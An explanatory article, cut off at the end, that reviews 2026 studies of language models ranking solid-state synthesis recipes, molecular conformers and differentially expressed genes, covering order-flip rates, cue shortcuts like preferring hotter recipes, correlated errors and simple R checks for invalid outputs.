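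To make an oxide by solid-state synthesis, a chemist mixes and grinds powders, then heats them in a furnace, often for hours at around 1,000 °C. The product usually contains by-products, and its purity is the share of its weight made up by the intended compound. In *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?*, van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues (2026) fired each of eight oxides under the same 30 conditions and measured the purity of all 240 products by X-ray diffraction. Crystalline powders scatter X-rays in a pattern of peaks, which a program fits with a mixture of known crystals. A specialist checked every fit. The purities are uncertain by one or two percentage points. The results include many failed syntheses, which chemists rarely publish.

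The judge was GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from the summer of 2026. In each prompt, the researchers gave it the formula of the target material and two recipes, and asked which recipe was more likely to give the higher purity. A recipe lists the starting powders, the grinding steps, the peak temperature, the time at that temperature, the furnace atmosphere and a "thermal budget", which is temperature multiplied by time, summed over the whole firing. The only valid answers were A and B. Thirty recipes make 435 pairs, and the researchers asked about each pair in both orders, so one material took 870 requests. Classifying the recipes in batches would have taken far fewer requests, but separate pairs make it easy to see which differences between two recipes affect the answer.

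Pairwise accuracy was 0.72 across all materials, excluding pairs with equal purity. It ranged from 0.45 to 0.86 for individual materials. A model with no knowledge of chemistry would score 0.5.

### From verdicts to a ranking

van Tilborg and colleagues turned the verdicts into a ranked list by fitting Bradley-Terry strengths to them. Three recipes are enough to show how the fit works. Suppose the model compares recipes A, B and C in both orders, with these results:

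| Pair | Winner, first order | Winner, swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A |
| B and C | B | B |
| A and C | A | C |

A has three wins, B has two and C has one. The fit looks for strengths at which each recipe's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Only differences between strengths matter, so we can set B to zero. By symmetry A then has some strength $d$ and C has $-d$. A plays B twice and C twice, which gives

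$$2\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-2d}}\right] = 3,$$

and the solution is $d \approx 0.76$. With these strengths, A beats B with probability 0.68 and beats C with probability 0.82. The direct comparison of A and C was a draw, yet the fit puts A well ahead of C, because A beat B and B beat C.

If every pair is compared equally often, counting wins is enough, because it gives the same order as the strengths. The model is useful when some pairs are missing, since a win against a strong recipe then counts for more than a win against a weak one. A recipe that wins all its comparisons would get an infinite strength, because a larger value would always fit the results better. van Tilborg and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large strengths.

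In the example, whichever of A and C came first won. The Bradley-Terry model can include such a preference as an extra term, as *DIAL* (2026), a paper on correcting language-model judges, points out. For a recipe $i$ in first position and a recipe $j$ in second,

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i - s_j + b)}},$$

where a positive $b$ favours the first position. Asking for every pair in both orders gives each recipe the same number of turns in front, so $b$ hardly affects the ranking even if the researcher leaves it out.

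### When the order of presentation decides

A pair flips if swapping the order of the two recipes changes the winner. With GPT-5.6-Sol, 9 percent of the pairs flipped, ranging from 1 to 18 percent depending on the material. These rates are low compared with those in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), where 24 to 53 percent of the pairs flipped when four models chose between summaries.

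A flip can also come from run-to-run variation, because the second request might have produced a different winner even without the swap. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) separates the two effects for an AI system called JEV in comparisons of political statements. Identical requests produced the same winner 98.6 percent of the time, while swapping the order changed the winner in 8.5 percent of cases in one dataset and 8.8 percent in another. The order therefore caused most of the flips. It had little effect on the fitted scores, which correlated at 0.982 between the two orders.

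Verdicts that flip tend to be less accurate. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four models on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The models were right on 60 to 69 percent of the pairs where their verdict did not flip and on 47 to 51 percent of the pairs where it did. For the recipes, materials with higher flip rates also tended to have lower accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.79.

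But most of the errors on recipes have nothing to do with order. When a pair flips, one of its two verdicts is right and the other wrong. If $f$ is the share of pairs that flip and $a_s$ the accuracy on the pairs that don't, overall accuracy is

$$a = \frac{f}{2} + (1-f)\,a_s.$$

With $a = 0.72$ and $f = 0.09$, $a_s$ is 0.74, so discarding every flipped pair would raise accuracy by two points. Flipped pairs account for 4.5 of the 28 percentage points of error. The other 23.5 points, more than four fifths of all errors, come from pairs for which the model chose the same wrong recipe twice.

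### Hiding parts of the recipe

To find out which information the verdicts depended on, van Tilborg and colleagues masked (hid) parts of the prompt and repeated the same comparisons. If accuracy drops, the model was using the hidden part. The table gives GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy for each material. "No chemistry" means the prompt omitted both the target's formula and the starting powders, and "no temperature" means it omitted both the peak temperature and the thermal budget.

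| Material | Full prompt | No chemistry | No temperature | No atmosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 (new) | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| M2 (new) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| M3 (new) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| M4 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| M5 (known) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| M6 (known) | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| M7 (known) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| M8 (known) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
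| All | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

The model still got 68 percent of the comparisons right when it wasn't told what material it was making, and 56 percent when it wasn't given temperatures. The abstract gives these figures for six materials whose purity depends strongly on temperature, but the detailed results give them for all eight. For M3 to M8, presumably those six, the simple average of the table's rows falls from 0.76 to 0.74 without chemistry and to 0.59 without temperature, so removing temperatures lowers accuracy more in both sets.

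The cue is that hotter recipes are better. When the temperatures differed, GPT-5.6-Sol picked the hotter recipe in 72 percent of comparisons with the full prompt and 88 percent with the chemistry hidden. The rule is reasonable, since solids react slowly and heat helps. Accuracy on a material depends closely on how well the rule works for that material, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between accuracy and the material's own purity–temperature correlation.

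M1, whose purity falls as the temperature rises, is the exception where including the chemistry helped. With the chemistry hidden, the model was right on only a quarter of the pairs, about what one would expect if it was choosing the hotter recipe. It was right on 62 percent when the prompt included the formula and powders, so something in that information stopped it from simply choosing the hotter recipe. On M2 the chemistry seems to have hurt, though the difference is small enough to be luck.

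Masking a value does not always remove its information, because the prompt may contain the same information elsewhere. The study also tested GPT-5.6-Luna, a smaller and cheaper model. Hiding only the peak temperature lowered Luna's accuracy from 0.73 to 0.64, hiding only the thermal budget lowered it by one point, and hiding both lowered it to 0.58. Luna could apparently recover part of the missing temperature from the thermal budget, so a researcher who had masked only the peak temperature would have underestimated how much the verdicts depend on it.

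With the chemistry hidden, GPT-5.6-Sol became less accurate but more consistent, and the share of pairs that flipped fell from 9 to 6 percent. One plausible reason is that a single number is easier to compare consistently than a set of conflicting considerations. When the researchers hid all the process details, leaving almost nothing to distinguish the recipes, accuracy was 0.49 and 46 percent of the pairs flipped, both close to what random guessing would produce.

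### Could the model have remembered the answers?

Language models train on much of the published literature, so a model might rank recipes for a well-known oxide by recalling which ones worked. To guard against this, van Tilborg and colleagues included three oxides (M1 to M3) that had never appeared in print, so no training text could contain a recipe for them. They also keep the compositions of nearly all the materials secret, which should keep the purities out of later models' training data. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the diffraction fits or repeating the masking on the same oxides. The only material named is M7, lithium lanthanum zirconium oxide, which many groups study for use in batteries. Accuracy for M7 is the lowest of the four known materials.

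Accuracy was 0.78 on the known materials and 0.62 on the new ones. The gap could equally come from recall of published recipes or from the temperature rule, since the average correlation between purity and temperature is 0.68 for the known materials and 0.02 for the new ones. Recalling a recipe requires the identity of the oxide, so masking the chemistry should reduce accuracy most on the known materials. Instead, accuracy fell by 3 points on the known materials and by 9 on the new ones. This is evidence against recall as the main explanation, but with four materials in one group and three in the other, even the original gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

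### A rule with no language model in it

If a model mostly prefers hotter recipes, a one-line rule might do as well. Van Tilborg and colleagues simulated a laboratory campaign in which a chemist tries the three most promising recipes in each round, learns their purities and continues until no recipes are left. They compared GPT-5.6-Sol with a fixed rule that ranks recipes by temperature and time in the furnace, and with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that fits a smooth surface to the purities measured so far. The Gaussian process used five features of each recipe, such as peak temperature and whether the furnace contained air. The table shows ranking efficiency, which measures how well each method orders the recipes over the whole campaign. Perfect order gives about 1 and random order about 0.5.

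| Method | All materials | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol with results in the prompt | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Temperature rule | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian process | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Random order | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Overall, the language model and the temperature rule are practically tied (p = 0.82). On a second measure, which rewards putting the best recipes at the top, the rule is clearly ahead, at 0.57 against 0.38. That measure matters more for a chemist who wants one good sample quickly. On M1, however, the rule does much worse than random and the language model doesn't. A chemist who doesn't know in advance whether heat helps might reasonably accept the model's lower score on the second measure to avoid that risk.

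The Gaussian process starts with no data to fit, and in the first round its ranking is slightly worse than random. By the second round it matches the language model, and by the third it has found more of the best recipes than the language model has. So the language model's advantage in finding good recipes lasts for about two rounds, or six experiments.

Adding measured results to the prompt improved the ranking on seven of the eight materials. Gupta, Hartford and Liu had less success with their agents, which did equally well on shuffled results. But adding measured results led to an improvement of only 0.004 on M1, the one material where the temperature rule points the wrong way.

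### Steady and wrong on M2

M2 shows most clearly why consistency can't substitute for validity. Its accuracy was 0.45. No material had a flip rate above 18 percent, so the model named the same winner in both orders for at least 82 percent of the M2 pairs. Putting 0.45 and 0.18 into the formula above gives an accuracy of 0.44 for the verdicts that did not flip, so keeping only those verdicts would not have helped. A lower flip rate would change the 0.44 very little.

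The model's pairwise accuracy of 0.45 on M2 does not show that it ranks the recipes backwards, because random orderings of 30 recipes average 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. M2 is also hard to rank because none of its recipes seems to have reached much more than 35 percent purity, so the differences between them are small. The model probably cannot usefully rank the M2 recipes, and its flip rate is only a weak sign of this.

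### Fourteen prompts with the same accuracy

Before the main experiment, van Tilborg and colleagues tried 14 versions of the prompt on GPT-5.6-Luna. The plainest contains just the question and the two recipes. Others add a checklist, more details of the firing, or a hint, such as to imagine the ideal recipe first. Some of these supply new information, so not all 14 are prompt variants in the strict sense.

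Accuracy stayed between 0.71 and 0.73 across the prompts, but the share of comparisons in which Luna picked the hotter recipe ranged from 0.65 to 0.95. The two prompts at these extremes both had an accuracy of 0.71, yet they must have produced different winners in at least 30 percent of the comparisons between recipes with different temperatures. Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancelled out, so accuracy alone didn't show the prompt's effect. These changes may not cancel out for a chemist working with one particular material.

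The prompt with the full checklist includes a one-line instruction to prioritize temperature over small deviations in composition. Removing that line lowered the share of hotter picks from 0.95 to 0.80 but barely changed accuracy, which went from 0.71 to 0.72. The two prompts with the lowest flip rates, 5 and 6 percent, were again among the least accurate, and both had a hotter-pick share of 0.95.

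The researchers chose the plain prompt because it did best on the same 240 syntheses that they later used for the main results, which can inflate a score. The prompts scored within two points of each other, so this probably made no real difference. They then used the prompt unchanged with GPT-5.6-Sol. The larger model was no better overall (0.72 against Luna's 0.73), but the similar averages again hide a difference on M1, the material where the rule fails. There, the larger model scored 0.62 and Luna scored 0.48.

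### Thirty shapes of the same molecule

The second study uses only the positions of atoms, without recipes, formulas or temperatures. A molecule can change shape without breaking bonds because parts of it rotate around single bonds. The different shapes are called conformers. For example, a chain with a hydroxyl group at one end and a nitrogen atom at the other can stretch out, or curl up until the two ends attract each other. Conformers with lower energy are more stable. At room temperature, an energy difference of 2 kilocalories per mole makes the less stable conformer roughly thirty times rarer, other things being equal.

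Semakin, Losev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Language Shapes the Emerging Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 28 language models to rank 30 conformers of each of 27 small organic molecules from most to least stable. All 30 conformers of a molecule went into one prompt as tables of atomic coordinates to eight decimal places, about 29,000 characters for a typical molecule. The models had no tools and were not told the molecules' names. They had to write out their reasoning before giving the ranking.

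The reference energies come from a quantum-chemical calculation. For ten molecules, the researchers repeated it with a more accurate method that requires much more computation. The two methods agreed on the order of every pair that differed by at least 1.5 kilocalories per mole. Smaller differences are less certain, so the score is Kendall's tau computed only on pairs at least 2 kilocalories per mole apart. A model that orders 80 of 100 such pairs correctly scores 0.6. This leaves 3,802 pairs, about a third of the total, so scores would be lower if the closer pairs counted too. The overall score is the average of the scores for each molecule.

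For comparison, Semakin and colleagues ranked the same conformers with force fields, fast approximate formulas for a molecule's energy, and with a rule that only counts hydrogen bonds. A hydrogen bond is the attraction between a hydrogen atom attached to oxygen or nitrogen and another oxygen or nitrogen atom nearby.

| Method | Score, all clear pairs | Same result as pairwise accuracy | Score, equal numbers of hydrogen bonds |
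|---|---|---|---|
| MMFF94 force field (1996) | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| GFN-FF force field (2020) | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| UFF force field (1992) | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Counting hydrogen bonds | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0 |

Models from 2024 and early 2025 mostly scored close to zero, so progress has been fast. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that judged the recipes, scored well below GPT-6 Astra, which came out two months later, so the recipe results might also look different with a newer model. Among the force fields, GFN-FF is the fairest comparison because it works from the coordinates alone, as the language models do, whereas MMFF94 and UFF also received a list of which atoms are bonded. Still, a free program from 1996 scores far higher than every language model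 here.

Most of the molecules come from a public database that the models may have seen in training. Semakin and colleagues rotated every conformer in space, which changes all the coordinates but not the shape, so a model can't match the numbers to stored text. They also asked 13 of the models for the database energy of one conformer per molecule, inviting them to use anything they remembered. The estimates were poor, and their accuracy had little to do with how well a model ranked conformers. This doesn't quite rule out a vague memory of which shapes are stable, because wrong energies, like wrong redox estimates, could still be in the right order. The team also added two molecules, including a large ring-shaped one, because their conformers are absent from public data.

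### The pairs where hydrogen bonds mislead

In 805 of the 3,802 pairs, one conformer has more hydrogen bonds than the other, and in 715 of those 805 (89 percent) it is also the more stable one. In the other 90, the conformer with more hydrogen bonds is less stable, for instance because the molecule has to bend into a strained shape to form them.

Many recent models score close to 1 on the 715 conventional pairs. GPT-5 was the first to do so, even though it was not far above chance on pairs with equal numbers of hydrogen bonds. These models order the 90 unconventional pairs incorrectly almost as reliably as they order the conventional pairs correctly, and a higher score on the conventional pairs tends to come with a lower score on the unconventional ones. Among the models that beat MMFF94 on the conventional pairs, GPT-6 Astra has the best score on the unconventional pairs, at −0.72, which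 means that it puts about 86 percent of them in the wrong order.

Part of this drop comes from how the pairs were selected. The 90 pairs are exactly those where hydrogen bonding, usually a strong and reliable guide, gives the wrong ranking, so any imperfect method that takes it into account should do badly on them. GFN-FF also drops, from 0.72 to around zero, but a score near −0.7 is much worse. It suggests that the model decides almost entirely by whether a hydrogen bond is present.

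The overall score doesn't reveal the problem because the unconventional pairs are only 2.4 percent of the total. The counting rule also can't fully explain Astra's performance, since it can't rank the 2,997 pairs with equal numbers of hydrogen bonds, and Astra scores 0.66 on those. As with temperature, the model relies mainly on one cue but also has some further knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 suggested that hydrogen bonds were central when the researchers used it for brainstorming, and they then tested the idea.

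Semakin and colleagues conclude more broadly that models best understand the parts of physics that chemists have precise words for. Hydrogen bonds have a clear definition, while strain spreads over a whole ring and is hard to describe in a sentence. As evidence, they report that many models rank a molecule better when the models' explanations mention hydrogen bonds more often. This is suggestive at most, because the molecules that lead models to mention hydrogen bonds may just be easier to rank.

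In one experiment in the study, by contrast, changing the prompt's wording affected the model's explanations much more than the quality of its rankings. The standard prompt suggests considering hydrogen bonds, ring strain and a few other effects. The researchers removed these suggestions and ran Muse Glimmer 30B, a smaller model from Meta, on all the molecules again. Its explanations used a third less hydrogen-bond vocabulary, but its score went from 0.30 to 0.33, a difference well within chance. Molecules that were hard under one prompt also tended to be hard under the other, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two sets of scores.

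### Three shuffles

Every model ranked each molecule's conformers three times, and each time the conformers were listed in a new random order with new numbers. This prevents a preference for early or late positions from helping or hurting any particular conformer. Semakin and colleagues average the three scores and do not report the spread between them, which could have shown how reproducible the rankings are. The standard deviations they publish describe differences between molecules. Since each shuffle was also a fresh run, usually with random sampling, the spread would have combined the effect of order with run-to-run variation. A fourth run that repeated one of the shuffles exactly would have allowed a rough separation of the two effects.

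The average still limits how much the rankings can have varied on the unconventional pairs, which matter most. If Astra gets 86 percent of these pairs wrong in an average run, at most $3 \times 14 = 42$ percent of them can have been ordered correctly in at least one of the three runs. All three shuffles must therefore have produced the same wrong order for at least 58 percent. (These shares, like the score, are averages over molecules.) A chemist who kept only the orderings on which all three shuffles agreed would have kept these errors and felt more confident about them.

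### Errors that every version shares

A simple way to write this down is to split the error on item $i$ in version $v$ into two parts,

$$e_{iv} = c_i + r_{iv},$$

where $c_i$ is the same in every version and $r_{iv}$ changes from one to the next. Versions can be rewordings, shuffles or repeated runs. Any comparison between versions takes a difference in which $c_i$ drops out, so no amount of rewording or reshuffling can reveal it. Averaging has the same limit, because it shrinks $r_{iv}$ and leaves $c_i$ as it was.

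How large the shared part is depends on the task. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured it for small models making rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from the same model to the same question had a correlation of 0.906. If $N$ answers have errors that correlate at $r$, their average is only as good as that of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\,r}$$

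independent answers. Thirty answers from one model are then worth 1.1 independent ones. Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. Their errors still correlated at 0.591, which makes thirty answers worth 1.65.

Votes among models have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice test with 15 models, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Restricting the vote to strong models does not seem to help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. The conformers are an extreme case, because a vote among the models best at conventional pairs would get most of the 90 unconventional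 ones wrong.

Stable errors also occur in tasks other than ranking. Riasat obtained gene lists that were nearly identical from run to run but sometimes had no gene in common with the correct list. Finding the errors on recipes and conformers took measured or computed values and a guess about which cue the model was following. The guess matters because a random check can easily miss the problem. Among 100 conformer pairs drawn at random, only two or three would be unconventional, so a model that failed on all of them would lose only two or three percentage points of accuracy. A chemist who suspects a shortcut can test for it better by separately scoring the items on which the shortcut and the reference values disagree.

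## Selecting genes from a table of statistics

Checking the recipe and conformer rankings took furnace runs and quantum chemistry. Gene selection is much easier to check when the prompt contains everything needed to work out the right answer. In March 2026, Riasat used such a task to test whether three language models select the right genes from a table of statistics and whether they select the same ones every time.

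### The table and its exact answer

Cells copy their active genes into RNA, and sequencing machines can count the RNA fragments from each gene in a tissue sample. A differential-expression analysis compares these counts between two groups of samples, such as those from treated and untreated patients, to find genes whose activity differs. DESeq2, a widely used program for this, produces a table with one row per gene. The rows below are from a fruit fly example in the DESeq2 manual published by Bioconductor, a project that distributes free biology software.

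| gene | baseMean | log2FoldChange | lfcSE | stat | pvalue | padj |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBgn0000017 | 4359 | −0.24 | 0.13 | −1.88 | 0.061 | 0.290 |
| FBgn0261565 | 620 | −0.29 | 0.14 | −2.09 | 0.036 | 0.206 |
| FBgn0261570 | 3213 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 2.34 | 0.019 | 0.133 |

The first number is the gene's average count. The log2 fold change is the effect size. A value of 1 means that activity doubled, and the 0.30 in the last row means it rose by about 23 percent. The next two numbers are the effect's standard error and the effect divided by that error. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the gene's activity did not really differ.

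With thousands of genes, p-values alone mislead. If 10,000 genes do not differ at all, about 500 of them will still have a p-value below 0.05. DESeq2 therefore adds an adjusted p-value, padj, using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and computes

$$\text{padj}_{(i)} = \min_{k \ge i} \frac{m \, p_{(k)}}{k}.$$

Selecting every gene with a padj of at most 0.05 keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected genes, at or below 5 percent. The second gene above has a p-value of 0.036, but its padj is far above the cutoff.

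Once the table exists, selecting genes by a threshold means comparing one column with a number, so there is only one correct list. Riasat's table came from public lung cancer data. No genes had a padj of 0.05 or less, while 35 had a padj between 0.05 and 0.10, and 127 had one between 0.05 and 0.15.

The list is exact only for this table. Khalifa, Thébault and colleagues used the same public dataset in *Immune changes in hilar tumor draining lymph nodes* (2023) to compare lymph nodes from patients who had or had not received chemoradiotherapy before surgery. They found 1,001 genes at the 0.05 threshold, even though they also required each gene's activity to at least double or halve. Riasat describes the data as tumour and lymph-node samples, but the dataset's record, OmicsDI's *Molecular and immune changes in tumor draining lymph nodes*, lists 25 lymph-node samples and no tumours. The two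 analyses must have grouped, selected or processed the samples differently. This doesn't invalidate the test of the models, because the reference lists come from the same table that the models received. For a biologist, though, the difference between 0 and 1,001 genes would matter far more than anything a language model did with the table.

### Ten identical answers

Riasat sent each prompt ten times to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, without tools. The table below shows the main results. Except in the last row, the numbers are Jaccard indices, where 1 means two selections contain the same genes and 0 means they have none in common.

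| Prompt | Comparison | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: all genes with padj up to 0.05 | with the reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| P5: all genes with padj from 0.05 to 0.10 | with the reference | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| P6: the best 20 of 127 borderline genes | with the reference | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| P6 | between repeated runs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| P7a and P7b: two wordings of P6 | between the wordings | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
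| P9: a ranked list | names not in the table, per run | 0 | 0 | 20 |

On P6, each model returned the same genes in all ten of its runs. Gemini's selection matched the reference list exactly, GPT-5.2's included 5 of the 20 reference genes, and Claude's included none. Two random selections of 20 from 127 genes share about 3 on average, so GPT-5.2 did little better than chance. Judged only by their repeated runs, all three models would have seemed equally reliable.

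Riasat switched off random sampling by setting a parameter called temperature to 0, which makes the perfect repeatability less remarkable. The ten runs therefore provide little evidence of how much results vary from run to run at ordinary settings.

The temperature setting also makes the comparison between models less fair. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the model accepts a temperature setting only when its reasoning is off, which is the default. GPT-5.2 therefore probably answered without working through the table first. Gemini 3 reasons at the "high" level by default, and Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* advises against temperatures below 1.0 because they can degrade performance. The results are weak evidence of which of these models is better at the task, and newer models have since replaced all three.

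### What the scores hide

P5 leaves no room for interpretation because it asks only for genes whose padj lies in a given range. Riasat reports the overlap coefficient as well as the Jaccard index for this prompt, and the length of each model's list can be worked out from the two, assuming that all ten runs gave the same list. GPT-5.2's Jaccard index of 0.47 and overlap coefficient of 0.74 fit a list of 46 genes, made up of 26 of the 35 correct genes and 20 incorrect ones.

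Gemini, by contrast, probably returned too many genes. Its overlap coefficient was 1.00 but its Jaccard index was only 0.28, which fits a list of 123 to 127 genes that included all 35 correct ones. Exactly 127 genes have a padj between 0.05 and 0.15, so Gemini probably returned all of these and did not apply the upper limit of 0.10. A biologist could correct this by filtering Gemini's list again, but filtering GPT-5.2's list would not recover the genes it missed.

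The correct answer to P1 is an empty list, because the table contains no differentially expressed (DE) genes. GPT-5.2 and Gemini got this right, but so would a model that returned an empty list for every table, so the prompt is a weak test by itself. Riasat's summary of Claude's score is that it "fails to recover DE genes", but Claude's mistake was apparently to name genes that weren't differentially expressed. For anyone planning follow-up experiments, that is more dangerous than missing real ones.

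The P6 scores are harder to interpret because the instructions in the prompt are to use both effect size and padj, but the reference list is ordered by padj alone. A model could therefore lose points for following the prompt, and Gemini's perfect score suggests that it ignored effect size.

GPT-5.2's score of 0.14 might come from a sensible rule. A common way to combine the two criteria is to multiply the size of the log2 fold change by $-\log_{10}(\text{padj})$. For padj values from 0.05 to 0.15, the second factor only varies between 1.30 and 0.82, so the fold change would largely decide the order. A model could apply this rule correctly and still select few of the genes in the reference. P5 is therefore better evidence than P6 that a model can repeat a wrong answer. Riasat reports that the threshold tasks also typically produced identical outputs from run to run.

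### Two wordings or two instructions?

P7a and P7b both ask for the 20 genes most likely to be "true positives" among the 127. P7a tells the model to decide "using both effect size (|log2FoldChange|) and statistical evidence (padj)". P7b tells it to prioritise "PRIMARILY by effect size" and to "use padj ONLY to break ties or near-ties".

Riasat introduces them as "semantically equivalent prompts that differ only in wording", but later acknowledges that they may prioritise different objectives. They are not equivalent. P7b demotes padj from one of two criteria to a tie-breaker, and this can change the correct answer completely. Suppose a model has to choose two of these four invented genes:

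| Gene | log2 fold change | padj |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0.6 | 0.052 |
| G2 | 0.8 | 0.060 |
| G3 | −2.9 | 0.110 |
| G4 | 3.4 | 0.140 |

Ranking by effect size selects G3 and G4, while ranking by padj selects G1 and G2. P7a includes both criteria without specifying their weights, so it has no single correct answer. Multiplying the two criteria as above selects G3 and G4, but averaging each gene's two ranks leaves all four tied.

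If $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the correct selections for two prompts, a model that follows both perfectly will give selections whose Jaccard index is $J(R_a, R_b)$, which equals 1 only if $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the same. A model overreacts to wording if its selection changes when the correct one doesn't. When the correct selection does change, a model that changes its selection may be following instructions, and one that keeps the same selection has probably ignored them.

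This changes how the P7 scores can be interpreted. Gemini's two lists shared only 3 genes, which makes it by far the most sensitive of the three models on Riasat's measure. But an overlap of about 3 is also what one would expect if Gemini ranked by padj for P7a, as it seems to have done for P6, and by fold change for P7b, provided the two orders are roughly unrelated. GPT-5.2's lists shared 17 genes, which would make sense if it already ranked mainly by effect size for P7a. Claude's lists were identical, so it either found the same genes best by both criteria or did not respond to the new instruction. Sorting the table by fold change and comparing the top 20 with each model's P7b list would do much to settle this, but Riasat does not report that comparison.

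The study does contain a pair of real prompt variants, P6 and P7a. They describe the task in the same words, and P7a only adds a few rules, such as returning exactly 20 different genes. Riasat does not report how much the answers to the two prompts overlap, but the raw outputs are public, so anyone could compute it.

Another problem with P7b is that a large fold change isn't good evidence that a gene is a true positive. Genes with few RNA fragments often show large fold changes by chance. Love, Huber and Anders (2014), in *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2*, split a set of mouse samples in half and ranked the genes in each half. Of the 100 genes with the largest raw fold changes in one half, only 21 were among the top 100 in the other. After DESeq2 shrank the poorly supported fold changes towards zero, the overlap rose to 81. Riasat doesn't say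 whether the fold changes in the table were shrunken. If they were not, a model that didn't follow P7b and kept ranking by padj might have returned the more useful list.

### Twenty names from nowhere

On P9, Claude returned 20 names per run that looked like gene names but did not appear in the table. Since the task was to rank a top 20, these were presumably the entire list. The same invalid names appeared in repeated runs, so repeating the prompt would not have exposed them.

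Riasat treats this as hallucination, meaning that the model made the names up. That may be right, but Claude's other results suggest a simpler possibility, that the table never reached Claude in readable form and Claude answered with the same familiar cancer genes each time. This would explain why it named genes on P1, matched nothing on P5 and P6, gave identical answers to P7a and P7b, and returned only invalid names on P9. A mismatch between naming systems might also be the cause. Many gene tables use database codes, and if a model translates the codes into common gene names, a script that looks for exact matches will reject every one. Reading a few raw outputs might be enough to tell these explanations apart.

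Ordinary misreading is a less likely cause. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often small models, with up to 20 billion parameters, cite a wrong value from a table or leave out a required one. Qwen3-8B made such errors in 14.0 percent of its answers on a standard set of table questions. After making an error, models often repeated it instead of going back to the table. Such errors could explain some of GPT-5.2's wrong genes on P5, but they would rarely produce a list with no valid names.

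The length of the table might also matter. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators* (2026) compared filtering a table's rows one at a time with filtering them all in a single prompt, as Riasat did. Filtering one row at a time was safer for most models, but GPT-5 did better with all the rows at once. The paper suggests that models with less capacity for long inputs, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, may perform worse as the prompt grows.

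Riasat worked alone and used one dataset, so a single mistake in preparing the table or matching the names could have affected every result for Claude. Until someone rules out such a mistake, the zeros are better evidence that a pipeline can fail consistently than that Claude Opus 4.5 can't select genes.

### Checks that take one line

Whatever the cause, a very simple check would have caught the invalid names. In R, the programming language in which DESeq2 runs, it takes one line. If `tab` is the input table and `answer` the list of names from the model, these commands cover most of the failures above:

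```r
setdiff(answer, tab$gene)                              # names not in the table
answer[duplicated(answer)]                             # names listed twice
tab[tab$gene %in% answer, c("gene", "padj")]           # look up the real padj values
tab$gene[which(tab$padj > 0.05 & tab$padj <= 0.10)]    # the correct answer to P5
```

The first command should return nothing. For Claude on P9, it would have returned all 20 names. The third command would have shown that most of Gemini's genes on P5 had a padj above 0.10. Under P1 and P5, the model must also state how many genes it found, so a script can compare that number with the length of the list.

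Checking answers in code is more dependable than asking the model to be careful. Yang and colleagues added an instruction not to omit, miscite or invent anything, but the share of Qwen3-8B's answers with such errors fell only from 14.0 to 12.5 percent.

The last command solves P5, so the task does not require a language model. A researcher who prefers to describe the filter in words can ask a model to write the command and then run it, which leaves one line to check instead of a list of genes. Because P5 is so simple, any disagreement on it is clearly an error, which is useful in a test, but the results may not carry over to criteria that no formula captures.

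The check on names can still be used for those criteria, but it only shows that the items exist. GPT-5.2's selection on P6 could have passed it with 20 valid names while sharing only 5 genes with the reference. A stronger test is to replace the gene names with arbitrary codes, shuffle the rows and ask again. The model should select the same rows as before if it is using the statistics, but its selection will probably change if it was relying on famous names or on position in the table.

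## Grouping scientific papers by theme and by stance

One column of the gene table determined which genes belonged on the list, but a collection of papers has no such column. A researcher who asks a language model to group 500 papers by theme usually lets the model set the themes, how many there are, and which paper goes where. All three can change from one run to the next.

### Same papers, different groups

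Suppose a model groups six papers on batteries. In the first run it puts A and B under cathodes, C and D under anodes, and E and F under recycling. In the second run it returns two groups, electrodes (A, B, C and D) and recycling (E and F). The second answer isn't wrong, only coarser. Six papers form 15 pairs. The first run puts 3 of them together, the second puts 7 together, and 3 pairs are together in both, so the adjusted Rand index is

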